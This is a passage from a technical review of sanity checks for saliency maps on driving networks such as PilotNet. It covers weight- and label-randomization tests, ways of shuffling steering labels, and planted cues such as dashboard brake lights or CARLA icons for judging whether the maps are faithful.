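where $A_5$ is the set of feature maps in the fifth layer and $g$ stands for the fully connected layers. Each average $\bar{A}_l$ depends only on the image and $\theta_c$, and each $U_l$ is fixed. The map $S$ is built entirely from these, so it has no dependence on $\theta_d$. If a tester replaces $\theta_d$ with random values $\theta_d'$, then

$$f'(x) = g\big(A_5(x;\theta_c);\,\theta_d'\big), \qquad S'(x) = S(x)$$

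The steering output is ruined, while every pixel of the map stays exactly the same. All the similarity scores equal 1.

In a cascade from the output down, the map therefore stays identical for the first three stages and can change only when the fifth convolutional layer is randomized. Randomizing the whole network at once would probably miss this problem, because it also replaces the convolutional weights, which can change the map. If a tester reversed the sign of the output layer's weights and bias, the car would steer right wherever it used to steer left, but the map would look the same. If the tester set those weights to zero, the steering command would be constant, but the map could still highlight the lane lines.

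VisualBackProp can't distinguish a network that uses the lane line to steer from one that uses a guardrail if the two differ only in their fully connected layers. If the lane line and the guardrail both produce strong activations in the convolutional layers, both will be bright in the map, even though the fully connected layers determine which one controls the steering.

The theory in the 2016 paper has the same limit. It defines a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer, and does not consider the steering output. With $\gamma(X)$ the value of pixel $X$, and $P$ a path from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, the defined contribution is

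$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X)\sum_P \prod_{e\in P} \frac{a_e}{a_e+b_e}\,w_e$$

where $a_e$, $b_e$ and $w_e$ are the activation, bias and weight at each connection on the path. The paper proves that VisualBackProp computes

$$\phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X) = c\,\gamma(X)\sum_P \prod_{e\in P} a_e$$

with $c$ a constant. The weights $w_e$ have dropped out, and their signs with them. A connection that suppresses a later unit counts in the same way as one that excites it.

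Bojarski and colleagues justify the method with the intuition that deeper feature maps contain less irrelevant information, so the last convolutional layer should hold mostly what the output needs. End-to-end training makes this plausible because it adjusts the convolutional layers to keep what helps with steering. But they also note that such training leaves no hard boundary between the layers that extract features and those that control the car. Some of the selection may therefore happen in the fully connected layers. In the paper's separate intervention test, moving the highlighted regions changed the steering much more than moving the background did. So the maps may be roughly right for the trained PilotNet, even though they could not reveal a fault in its last three layers.

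The 2016 paper also reports that VisualBackProp's maps look very similar to those from LRP. How strongly this supports VisualBackProp depends on the version of LRP. If the maps from that version don't depend on the later layers, the two methods could agree and both be wrong about which parts of the image affect the steering.

*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), which used VisualBackProp, states that the method ignores the fully connected layers, so it is hard to say that the map shows the region that contributed to the output. *Deep Steering* (2017) used a variant that adds each layer's average back to the product, and reported that it highlighted lane markings, nearby vehicles and the outline of a valley. The added term also comes from the convolutional layers, so the derivation still holds for any layers after them.

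A similar derivation applies to attention maps, including those of transformer models such as CIL++. The last layer's attention weights depend on the earlier layers and on the last layer's queries and keys, the vectors it compares to compute how much information one token takes from another. They don't depend on anything the network computes afterward. Randomizing the layers that turn the tokens into steering and acceleration therefore changes the driving but leaves the attention map identical. Occlusion, RISE and Kernel SHAP avoid this problem because they use the final output, and Grad-CAM avoids it because the gradient passes through the upper layers.

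### Object detectors

Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Sixt and colleagues tested a steering network or a planner. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, came closer to driving by testing three pretrained detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0), although on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. For each detector, they computed maps with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. They explained both the class of a detection and the coordinates of its box, which are continuous outputs like a steering angle.

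They randomized the weights from the last layers downwards and compared the maps on 15 images. Besides SSIM, they scored six visual features, such as whether the randomized network's map looked like an edge drawing or had a different texture. Each combination of detector and method could score at most 7. All four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD. With Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients and its smoothed version scored 5, while the two forms of guided backpropagation scored 1.

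Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The scores mostly support this, but one reason they give, that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, complicates the comparison. Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLUs, so its top score on EfficientDet-D0 is also the ordinary gradient's score. On Faster R-CNN, the guided backpropagation maps contained a checkerboard pattern after randomization, which kept the SSIM high.

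The paper's verdicts are also inconsistent. According to the results section, all the methods pass, and the scoring rule allows this, because a method passes if its map changes in any one of the six respects. But according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 produces maps that pass, and SSD's maps are insensitive to its weights. The paper uses 15 images and scores assigned by eye, so it is better evidence for testing each detector separately than for ranking these three. An assessor shouldn't accept a test of Grad-CAM on one driving network as evidence about Grad-CAM on another.

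### Confounding by the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map can stay the same after randomization because of the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A map of a random network may well highlight that digit, and a faithful map of the trained network should too. The two maps are then similar even if the attribution method works perfectly. Something like this could happen with ImageNet, whose photographs often show one object near the centre.

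In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks that could have produced the same image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big]\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network and $S$ is the saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues used only the ordinary task for each dataset.

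To test this, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to report whether the half was missing. On intact digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one. They then placed a rectangle or a circle beside some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, as a faithful map should. It also gave correct maps when the input was a pair of small photographs and only one determined the label. They concluded that the model-randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

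This shows that the images can produce a failure, but it doesn't remove the concern about the upper layers. The networks compared in the digit experiments also had different convolutional weights. A network trained to identify shapes can learn convolutional filters that respond to shapes and hardly at all to digits. Guided backpropagation would then highlight the shape even if it ignored everything above the convolutional layers. The experiments would need to randomize only the upper layers to rule this out. The objection also doesn't affect the derivation for VisualBackProp, which holds for every image and task.

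Testers of driving networks can reduce the confounding by choosing frames with strong edges besides the lane line. If the lane line is the only strong edge, a random network and a trained one may both highlight it. A frame with a large billboard beside the road is more useful, because a random network has not been trained to favor the lane line over the billboard. Yona and Greenfeld warn, however, that even a careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot distinguish one attribution method from another.

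### Noise and surviving activations

Binder and colleagues found that the randomization test and occlusion tests rank saliency methods differently. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. But in their occlusion test with blurred patches, the patches guided backpropagation highlighted mattered more to the class score than those the other two methods highlighted. Several versions of LRP also beat the gradient methods. These results are averages over 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

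They trace part of the disagreement to noise, which lowers the similarity scores of gradient maps in deep ReLU networks. The rest arises because randomizing the upper layers changes the network less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain sky, the layers above them can't respond to it either. A faithful map therefore gives the sky a low score both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more similar.

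Strong activations also tend to survive. Suppose a unit in a random layer receives signals from a few strongly active units and many weak ones, with every strong activation at least $K$ times every weak one. Binder and colleagues proved that the weak group rarely contributes more than the strong one. The probability is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_{\text{weak}}/n_{\text{strong}}}}\right)$$

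For example, let 10 units respond strongly to a lane line and 90 units respond a tenth as strongly to the rest of the scene. Then $K = 10$, the square root is 3, and the probability is about 9%. The lane line will usually remain the largest influence on the random unit, and a faithful map should still show it. The proof covers only one unit, so for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on examples. In one, they randomized the upper layers of a VGG-16, and its LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish more than the water.

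Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, retain even more. Binder and colleagues approximate such a network as

$$\hat{f}(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x)$$

where $\theta_R$ are the random weights and $B(x)$ is the part that travels through the skip connection. When they randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34 classifier, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the maps hardly changed. The maps were right not to change, which a tester would see only by recording the outputs.

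These arguments partly defend VisualBackProp. Its maps show where activations are strong, and strong activations usually have a large influence on randomly weighted layers above. But the fully connected layers of a trained steering network aren't random. After training, they may give almost no weight to a billboard that produces strong activations, and a map of activations would still highlight it. The theorem also covers only the size of an influence, not whether an object pushes the steering left or right.

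Binder and colleagues accept that a change in the weights should affect the explanation if it affects the network's behaviour. They object to ranking the methods that pass, so a method with a similarity of 0.2 after randomization shouldn't count as better than one with 0.4. A method still clearly fails if its map stays identical when the steering changes a lot.

### Two modified versions

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two changes to the test in response to such criticisms, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) presented them again. One, the Smooth Model Parameter Randomisation Test (Smooth MPRT), averages over samples to reduce noise in the comparison, so a low similarity due only to noise should rise. Both papers report that the two changes make the test more reliable.

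The second, Efficient MPRT, replaces the similarity score with a measure of each map's complexity and checks whether complexity rises after full randomization. One such measure is entropy, which is low when a few regions hold most of the score and high when the score is spread evenly. A trained network should concentrate on particular objects, so its maps should be less scattered than a random network's. A map of pure noise is about equally complex before and after randomization, so noise alone no longer produces a good result.

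Efficient MPRT needs only one randomization, so it is attractive for a large driving network. But it randomizes the whole network, so it can't show which layers a map depends on. VisualBackProp could pass if random convolutional layers made its maps more scattered, even though the maps never depend on the fully connected layers. For a steering network, the tester should therefore run a second test that randomizes only the layers after the last one the attribution method uses. On PilotNet, this means randomizing the three fully connected layers and checking whether the map changes at all.

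## The data-randomization test

The data-randomization test also compares maps from two networks, but here the tester trains both. One network learns from the true labels. The other has the same architecture and trains on the same images, but the tester has shuffled the labels so they no longer match the images. If both networks produce the same maps, the maps can't show what the first network learned about the relationship between images and labels.

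### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with their small convolutional network and their fully connected one, but not on Inception v3 or ImageNet. They permuted all the training labels and trained each network until it got more than 95% of them right. A network can do this only by memorizing, because the images no longer predict the labels. Accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared each network's maps with those from the same architecture trained on the true labels, using the same test images, by eye and by rank correlation.

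The plain and smoothed gradient maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, unlike with random weights, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the integrated gradients maps, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST and traced that shape to the input-minus-baseline factor. Without the factor, the maps from the shuffled-label network looked random.

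It isn't obvious that the digit should disappear. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), maps from a shuffled-label network should avoid the parts of the image that mattered for the original task. But Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the model-randomization test applies here too, although their experiments covered only random weights. A network can memorize MNIST images only by their digits, because nothing else varies. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) adds some support by showing that training on random labels first could speed up or slow down learning of a later task, so such networks do learn something from the images.

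*GAM* (2021) and *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023), which each introduce an attribution method, ran the test with LeNet-5, another small network, on MNIST. Both treat the loss of a sensible map after label shuffling as a good result, so the same objection applies.

The test's outcome can also differ with other data. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) tested networks that identify a person's mental state from brain scans. Guided backpropagation was among the methods whose maps changed most after label shuffling. But when the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts of the scans, integrated gradients was better than guided backpropagation at finding the parts the network needed. As with random weights, a larger change doesn't mean a more faithful map. *Local Additive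 Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, likewise calls both randomization tests necessary but not sufficient.

### When a steering network cannot memorize

Steering networks often train on squared error, and a network that fails to memorize shuffled angles can still give the tester a normal-looking map. Let the true steering angle $Y$ have mean $\bar{y}$ and variance $\sigma^2$. After shuffling across all frames, the assigned angle $Y'$ has the same mean and variance but is unrelated to the image $X$. For any function $f$ that cannot single out individual training frames,

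$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y')^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-\bar{y})^2\big]$$

The cross term vanishes because $Y'-\bar{y}$ has mean zero regardless of the image. Training can't reduce $\sigma^2$, so the error is lowest when the network outputs the mean command, $f(x)=\bar{y}$, for every frame. Its input gradient is then zero everywhere.

In practice, training stops slightly short of this. The network computes $f(x)=\bar{y}+\varepsilon h(x)$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and $h$ is whatever variation remains. Dividing the gradient map by its largest value gives

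$$\frac{\varepsilon\,|\partial h/\partial x_i|}{\max_j \varepsilon\,|\partial h/\partial x_j|} = \frac{|\partial h/\partial x_i|}{\max_j |\partial h/\partial x_j|}$$

so $\varepsilon$ cancels. Suppose the largest gradient is 0.2 degrees per unit of brightness in the true-label network and 0.0002 in the other. After rescaling, both maps have a maximum of 1. One may show a lane line and the other noise, and the low similarity looks like a pass. But the tester has only compared a working network with a nearly constant one.

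When Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the data test on a detector of sonar debris, no method failed, but the raw maxima of the paired maps they printed differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. The rank correlation between a constant map and any other map is undefined. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) got nearly constant maps after randomizing the weights of two road-segmentation networks, and reported the correlation as undefined in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*.

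Steering networks can collapse in this way even with true labels. In *Experiments in Autonomous Driving Through Imitation Learning* (2020), a network trained with squared error gave the same command, nearly straight ahead, for any image. Most of its training angles were near zero. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) describes a network that performed poorly after heavy data augmentation. Its saliency map had almost no salient areas. A nearly constant output would explain the weak map, though poor training can produce one in other ways.

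### When it does memorize

A memorizing network has the opposite problem with its gradients. If two frames $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical, the network must change its output quickly between them:

$$\max \lVert \nabla f \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{|f(x_1)-f(x_2)|}{\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert}$$

where the maximum is over the straight line from one frame to the other. Suppose neighbouring frames are 5 units of brightness apart and their true angles differ by 0.1°. The gradient must reach at least 0.02 degrees per unit. If shuffling gives them angles 10° apart, it must reach 2. The network has to use small details that distinguish the frames, such as a shadow or the position of a passing car. Its map can then be evidence about a real dependence, whereas the rescaled map of a collapsed network mostly shows noise.

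*Local Redundancy* (2026) gives a lower limit on how much a network must store to fit random angles. For $n$ independent angles from a normal distribution, fitted with mean squared error $D$, it is

$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\ \text{bits}$$

A network that always outputs the mean angle has $D=\sigma^2$, so the limit is zero bits. For 100,000 frames, a standard deviation of 6° and a typical error of 1°, the limit is about 258,000 bits, or 32 kilobytes. Real steering angles cluster around zero and are not normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that a network with a million weights is unlikely to lack the storage to fit the randomized angles.

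Shuffled labels are harder to learn than the original ones. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) measured how many independent directions in the space of weights a network needs for training. A fully connected network needed about 750 on ordinary MNIST, but 190,000 to memorize 90% of the labels after shuffling. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) found that image classifiers fit random labels easily, but those networks had between 24 and 179 weights per training image. A compact steering network trained on millions of frames may have far fewer weights per frame. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) reports that small networks trained with squared error fitted random labels poorly on the original MNIST images. It suggests that this is because the images vary in too few independent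 ways, which could also be true of neighbouring video frames.

The tester has to shuffle the labels once and keep them fixed throughout training. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* notes that networks start to fit random labels after several passes through the data because the labels stay the same. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), reshuffling the labels on every pass kept accuracy at chance. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) found that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing also reduce memorization. If the tester turns them off for the shuffled-label network, the true-label network needs retraining without them too, because otherwise the maps may differ due to the training settings.

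### Ways of shuffling steering labels

Video frames come in clips, so there are several ways to shuffle the labels. The comparison below follows from the structure of the labels, not from published experiments. Suppose the steering angles average zero and have a variance of 36 squared degrees, with 32 from differences between clips and 4 from changes within a clip. The errors are in squared degrees.

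| Shuffle | What it destroys | What it preserves | Training error without memorization | Error on new drives, against true angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across all frames | The link between road and steering, and smooth steering over time | The overall distribution of angles | About 36 | 36 or more |
| Within each clip | The match between angle and moment | Each clip's average angle, and so most of the link to the road | About 4 | Possibly close to 4 |
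| Whole clips swapped | The link between road and steering | The overall distribution, and smooth steering within clips | About 36 | 36 or more |
| Every sign flipped | The direction of steering | The size of each angle and the features that predict it | Close to that of the true-label network | About 144 |

Shuffling across all frames is closest to the 2018 test. It is also the hardest to memorize, because neighbouring frames get unrelated angles. The permutation should be allowed to leave some labels in place. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that forcing every label to change leaks information. If the labels are "left", "straight" and "right", a frame relabelled "left" can't show a left-hand bend, and the network can learn from that.

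Shuffling within short clips does very little. On a long bend, neighbouring frames have nearly the same angle, so most frames get a label close to their own. If $B$ is the variance between clip averages and $W$ is the variance within clips, the expected correlation between the old and new angles is

$$\frac{B}{B+W} = \frac{32}{36} \approx 0.89$$

The network can still learn to steer left on left-hand bends. If its maps still show the lane line, the attribution method hasn't failed.

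**Swapping whole clips** looks like the best default for steering. The tester cuts the clips to equal length and gives the frames of one clip the whole sequence of angles from another. Neighbouring frames keep similar angles, so the network doesn't need the very steep gradients described above. It can memorize the angles by recognizing the clip, perhaps from a billboard, and roughly where the car is within it. A faithful map might highlight that billboard. However, this method leaves fewer units to shuffle. With 40 clips, the old and new angles can easily have a correlation of 0.15 or -0.15 by chance, so the tester should calculate the correlation before training.

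Flipping the sign of every label doesn't require the network to memorize anything, because it can use the same features and compute $f'(x)=-f(x)$. The gradient map should then mark the same places with opposite signs, giving a signed correlation near −1 and an unsigned one near +1. With Grad-CAM, the maps for $f$ and $-f$ should swap. Flipping the sign of each frame's label at random instead makes the average label for every frame zero, so a network that can't memorize will steer straight ahead even if it can recognize a sharp bend.

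### Checking that the shuffle worked

For classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues required 95% training accuracy. A comparable rule for steering would be a training error below 5% of the variance. In this example, that is 1.8 squared degrees, or a typical error of about 1.3°. If the training error stays near the full variance of 36, the network is only predicting the mean, and its map shouldn't count as either a pass or a failure.

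The tester should also measure the error on drives not in the training set. If the outputs average zero, have variance $v$ and are unrelated to the true angles, the expected error is $\sigma^2+v$. This is about 36 for a constant network and 72 for one whose outputs vary as much as real steering, so it helps to record the spread of the outputs too. An error clearly below 36 means the shuffled labels still carried some of the original relationship. If the tester instead flips the sign of every label, an accurate network should have an error near $4\sigma^2=144$ against the true angles, and a low error once the tester flips the signs of its outputs.

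### What the test adds and what it costs

Unlike a network with random weights, one that has memorized shuffled labels has learned something about road scenes. An attribution method might highlight vehicles whenever a network has learned filters that respond to them. Such a method would pass the weight-randomization test, because randomizing the weights destroys those filters and changes the map. But a shuffled-label network might also learn such filters, since vehicles help to distinguish one clip from another. If its maps highlight vehicles in the same way, an engineer can't take the original map as evidence that vehicles influence the learned steering. To check whether the similarity is a fault, the tester can erase a vehicle from the frame and measure the change in both networks' outputs. If both respond in the same way, the similar maps may be correct.

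The test can miss faults that a more targeted randomization would find. Training PilotNet on shuffled labels changes its convolutional layers, so VisualBackProp's map can change even though the map doesn't depend on the fully connected layers. If the tester freezes the convolutional layers and trains only the fully connected layers, the map will be identical for true and shuffled labels.

Randomizing weights takes no training, but the data test needs at least one extra training run, which can be very long because the network has to memorize shuffled labels. Thomas and colleagues normally trained for 40 passes through the data. With shuffled labels they used 2,000, 50 times as many, and reached between 85% and 99% training accuracy on their three datasets. If driving networks needed a similar increase, a one-day training run would take 50 days. It is also useful to train a second network on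 the true labels with another random seed, since retraining alone can change a map. Using fewer clips would shorten training, provided the networks being compared train on the same ones.

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no data-randomization test on driving data, though one may exist in a journal or a company's internal work. Safaei and colleagues came close when they randomized a steering network's weights and planted a known cue. A traffic-sign classifier would be easier to start with than a steering network, because its images are small and the 95% accuracy rule applies directly.

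## Planting a known cue in driving scenes

A saliency map can change when the weights or labels change and still mark the wrong part of the road. To check whether it marks the right part, a tester must already know at least one thing the network depends on. The tester can arrange this by adding a cue to the training scenes, making it predict the driving action, and confirming that the network relies on it.

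### The brake light on the dashboard

A car's dashboard can contain such a cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive by copying a human driver. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the training data well, but only network B drives well on the road. Network A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it. Causal confusion is the mistake of basing actions on something that merely accompanied the driver's actions.

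The light predicts braking so well because braking lasts for many frames. Suppose a camera records 10 frames a second, the driver brakes for 3 seconds in every 30, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A network that copies the light is wrong in only two of every 300 frames, one as braking starts and one just after it ends, so its accuracy is 99.3%. But when this network drives, it never brakes, because the light is off at first and turns on only after the network brakes.

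A faithful map of network A would highlight the light, even if a pedestrian ahead were the obvious reason to brake.

The two cars are hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues ran experiments with similar cues. They overlaid a symbol for the previous action on frames from three Atari games. In Pong, the network trained on these frames predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained on the original frames, but it scored lower when it played. They also report results from an earlier study of simulated driving, in which a network that was given the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one that wasn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). This fits causal confusion, though the collision figures alone don't show that the network was copying past actions.

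They suggest turning the light on or off and watching the expert to find out what causes the expert's braking. A tester of saliency maps should change the light and watch the network instead, because the map is supposed to show what the network uses.

### Building the scenes and confirming the cue

The same idea works for steering. Here the cue is a coloured board beside the road, blue before left-hand bends and orange before right-hand bends.

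1. Choose a cue that has no bearing on how the car should drive. Place it on either side of the road and at different distances, so that a map can't score well just by being bright in one fixed spot.
2. Set how often the cue agrees with the action. If left and right bends are equally common and the colour matches the bend with probability $p$, the correlation between them is $2p-1$. A value of $p=0.95$ gives 0.9, and $p=0.5$ makes the colour uninformative.
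3. Render each test scene three times with the same road, traffic and weather. The cue is on in one version (its colour matches the bend), off in another (no board) and reversed in the third (the other colour).
4. Train one network with the correlated cue and a control network with $p=0.5$. Include some scenes without boards in both training sets, so that an empty roadside isn't unfamiliar.
5. Run all three versions of each test scene through both networks and record the steering.
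6. Score the maps only if the cue changes the first network's steering by clearly more than the noise floor.

Suppose the first network steers 8° left on a left-hand bend with the cue on, 5° with it off and 2° with it reversed. If the road contributes $r$ and the board contributes $c$, and reversing the colour reverses the board's effect, then

$$r + c = 8, \qquad r - c = 2$$

so $r=5$ and $c=3$. The version without a board should give 5°, and it does. If it gave 7° instead, the effects wouldn't add up in this simple way, and a single score for the board would be hard to interpret. The control network should steer about the same in all three versions. A faithful map that explains the 8° relative to a straight, empty road gives the board 3° and the bend 5°, so a map that put its whole score on the board would also be wrong.

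A single correlation doesn't always describe the cue fully. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, planted background textures behind handwritten digits. In strongly biased images, a certain texture appears if and only if a certain digit does. In weakly biased images, the texture always accompanies that digit but also appears with others. In a set of 1,000 driving frames, a weakly biased brake cue might appear in all 100 braking frames and in 90 of the other 900. Every braking frame has the cue, but only 53% of the frames with the cue are braking frames, and the correlation is 0.69.

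The fifth step is needed even when a network performs well on scenes with the cue, because the network may not use the cue, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on just two images, one per class, and it classified both correctly. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The researchers then split each image into its two objects. The network still got 100% right from the edge objects alone, but only 50% from the central objects alone, which is no better than guessing. Anyone who assumed that the network used both objects would have judged a faithful saliency map to be wrong because it didn't highlight the central object.

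Two training images are an extreme case, but the same thing can happen whenever two features predict the same label. In the board example, the network can reach a low error using the road alone. If it ignores the boards, the tester can raise $p$ or make the road harder to see, perhaps by adding fog to some training scenes. The network may then use the board only in fog, so the test should include scenes with and without fog.

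To check whether their networks relied on the texture, Hoyer and colleagues tested them on images without the planted link and looked for a drop in accuracy on the biased digit. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) checked accuracy on new images for every combination of objects in SMERF, their synthetic benchmark. This is more thorough because many combinations differ by just one object. Both checks measure accuracy over many images, whereas a saliency map explains one. For driving scenes, comparing matched versions of a frame shows how much the cue matters in that frame.

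### Icons in CARLA scenes

Researchers have already planted cues in driving scenes to test training methods rather than saliency maps. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 human demonstrations of each of 10 driving tasks in the CARLA simulator and tracked where the drivers looked. Their method, GABRIL, trains the network's last convolutional layer to be most active where the driver looked, to try to prevent causal confusion.

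They added icons for the previous action to Atari games, not to the CARLA scenes. With the icons, plain imitation learning's score fell from 733.9 to 263.2 in DemonAttack but hardly changed in Freeway, from 22.43 to 22.14. The Freeway network may still have used the icon, because the player crosses a road mostly by moving the same way, so copying the last action may work well enough.

Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, used the same CARLA recordings and did add icons to them. Along the top of each frame, a red circle imitates a brake light and an arrow shows the steering direction, with its thickness indicating the throttle in the previous time step. The icons don't affect how the car moves or what the human driver did. Their training method, also called AutoFocus-IL, uses a model that handles both images and text to identify the objects that matter for the driver's action.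 It then builds a mask around those objects and penalises strong activations elsewhere. One version of the mask also includes the objects' positions in the previous four frames.

These are the CARLA driving scores, in per cent, which combine route success, safety and efficiency:

| Version of AutoFocus-IL | Routes | Without icons | With icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask uses earlier frames | Seen in training | 62.36 | 44.73 |
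| Mask uses earlier frames | Unseen | 30.17 | 26.76 |
| Mask uses current frame only | Seen in training | 49.83 | 34.93 |
| Mask uses current frame only | Unseen | 16.04 | 12.55 |

Without icons, plain imitation learning scored 47.83 on seen routes and 12.20 on unseen ones. Gong and colleagues attribute the lower scores with icons to causal confusion. For the version that uses earlier frames, the score with icons is 17.6 points lower on seen routes, a drop of about three times its standard error. The 3.4-point drop on unseen routes is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

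Before using these scenes to test maps, a tester would have to show that the icons change the network's output. The driving scores can't show this for a particular frame, and the icons also cover part of the image, which could affect driving in other ways. The tester can instead remove the red circle or reverse the arrow in a recorded frame and run the network again, without rendering a new scene. If the brake or steering output changes, the tester knows exactly which pixels caused it and can check whether the map marks them.

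The network for this test should be trained with plain imitation learning. GABRIL and AutoFocus-IL both shape the activations that Grad-CAM uses for its map, so a dark patch over the icon could result from the extra training loss. The guided attention maps of CIL++ have the same problem.

The icons are also easy to highlight because they stay near the top of the frame and have sharp edges, which an edge detector would mark too. Since software draws the icons after recording, the tester can move them around and add decoys in another colour that show a random action. The decoys have similar edges but carry no information. If the network does not use them, a faithful map should not highlight them.

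### Scoring a map against the cue

Let $G$ be the set of cue pixels and $s_i$ the absolute value of the map's score at pixel $i$. **Pointing accuracy** is the share of frames in which the pixel with the largest $s_i$ lies in $G$. It depends only on that pixel's location.

**Precision and recall** use the set $T$ of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T\cap G|}{|G|}$$

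Precision is the share of the marked pixels that belong to the cue, and recall is the share of the cue that the map marks. Some benchmarks combine them as intersection over union (IoU), $|T\cap G|/|T\cup G|$. If $K$ equals the number of cue pixels, precision and recall have the same value $q$, and the IoU is $q/(2-q)$. In that case, the common IoU threshold of 0.5 requires at least two thirds of the marked pixels to lie on the cue.

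**Attribution mass** is the share of the total score that falls on the cue:

$$m = \frac{\sum_{i\in G}s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, call this the localization score and count only positive attribution scores. Kim and colleagues call it the attribution focus level, and Zhang and colleagues call it soft precision.

These scores can disagree sharply about a small cue. Take a frame of 320 by 180 pixels with an icon of 24 by 24, which covers 1% of it. Let every icon pixel score 20 and every other pixel 1. The brightest pixel is on the icon, and so are the 576 highest-scoring pixels, so pointing accuracy, precision and recall are all perfect. Yet the attribution mass is only

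$$\frac{576 \times 20}{576 \times 20 + 57{,}024} \approx 0.17$$

The icon pixels would have to score 99 times as much as the others for the mass to reach 0.5. Comparing the mass with the icon's share of the frame, here 0.01, and with the mass on the same icon in the control network's map is therefore more useful. None of these scores measures whether an engineer who didn't know about the cue would notice it.

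Integrated gradients can get a perfect score if the tester uses the matched frame without the cue as the baseline. The two frames differ only in the cue and any shadow it casts, so all the attribution falls there, even if the network barely uses the cue. A blurred frame is a better baseline for this test because it allows other parts of the scene to receive attribution.

### Ground truth by construction

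Even after training, intervening on a board doesn't show which of its pixels the network uses or what else the network depends on. Rao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by controlling which inputs could reach the output. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and used attribution methods to explain the class score for one of them.

In an ordinary network, all four photographs can affect that score. When the grid contained two dogs of different breeds, occlusion marked both. This may have been correct, since one dog's features could have raised the score for the other breed. In a design called DiFull, the researchers therefore passed each photograph separately through the convolutional layers and gave it its own classification head, so the other photographs could not affect its score. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that mark anything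 resembling the class, whether or not the network uses it. In this test, a uniform map has a localization score of 0.25, and the ideal is 1. Some methods still marked photographs that could not affect the class score.

How a method ranks can depend on the layer where it is applied. Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the last convolutional one, which is easier than explaining the whole network back to the pixels. When the researchers applied methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) includes a less artificial design, DiPart, which keeps the separate heads but lets neighbouring photographs influence each other near their borders. For networks whose units each take input from only a small area, the results are very similar to those from DiFull.

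An engineer can apply the same idea to a planner with six cameras. In many planners, a separate encoder processes each camera image before a fusion stage combines them. If $h_j$ is the encoder for camera $j$ and $g$ stands for the fusion stage and everything after it, cutting off the rear camera means replacing its features with a constant $k$:

$$f(x) = g\big(h_1(x_1),\ldots,h_5(x_5),\,k\big)$$

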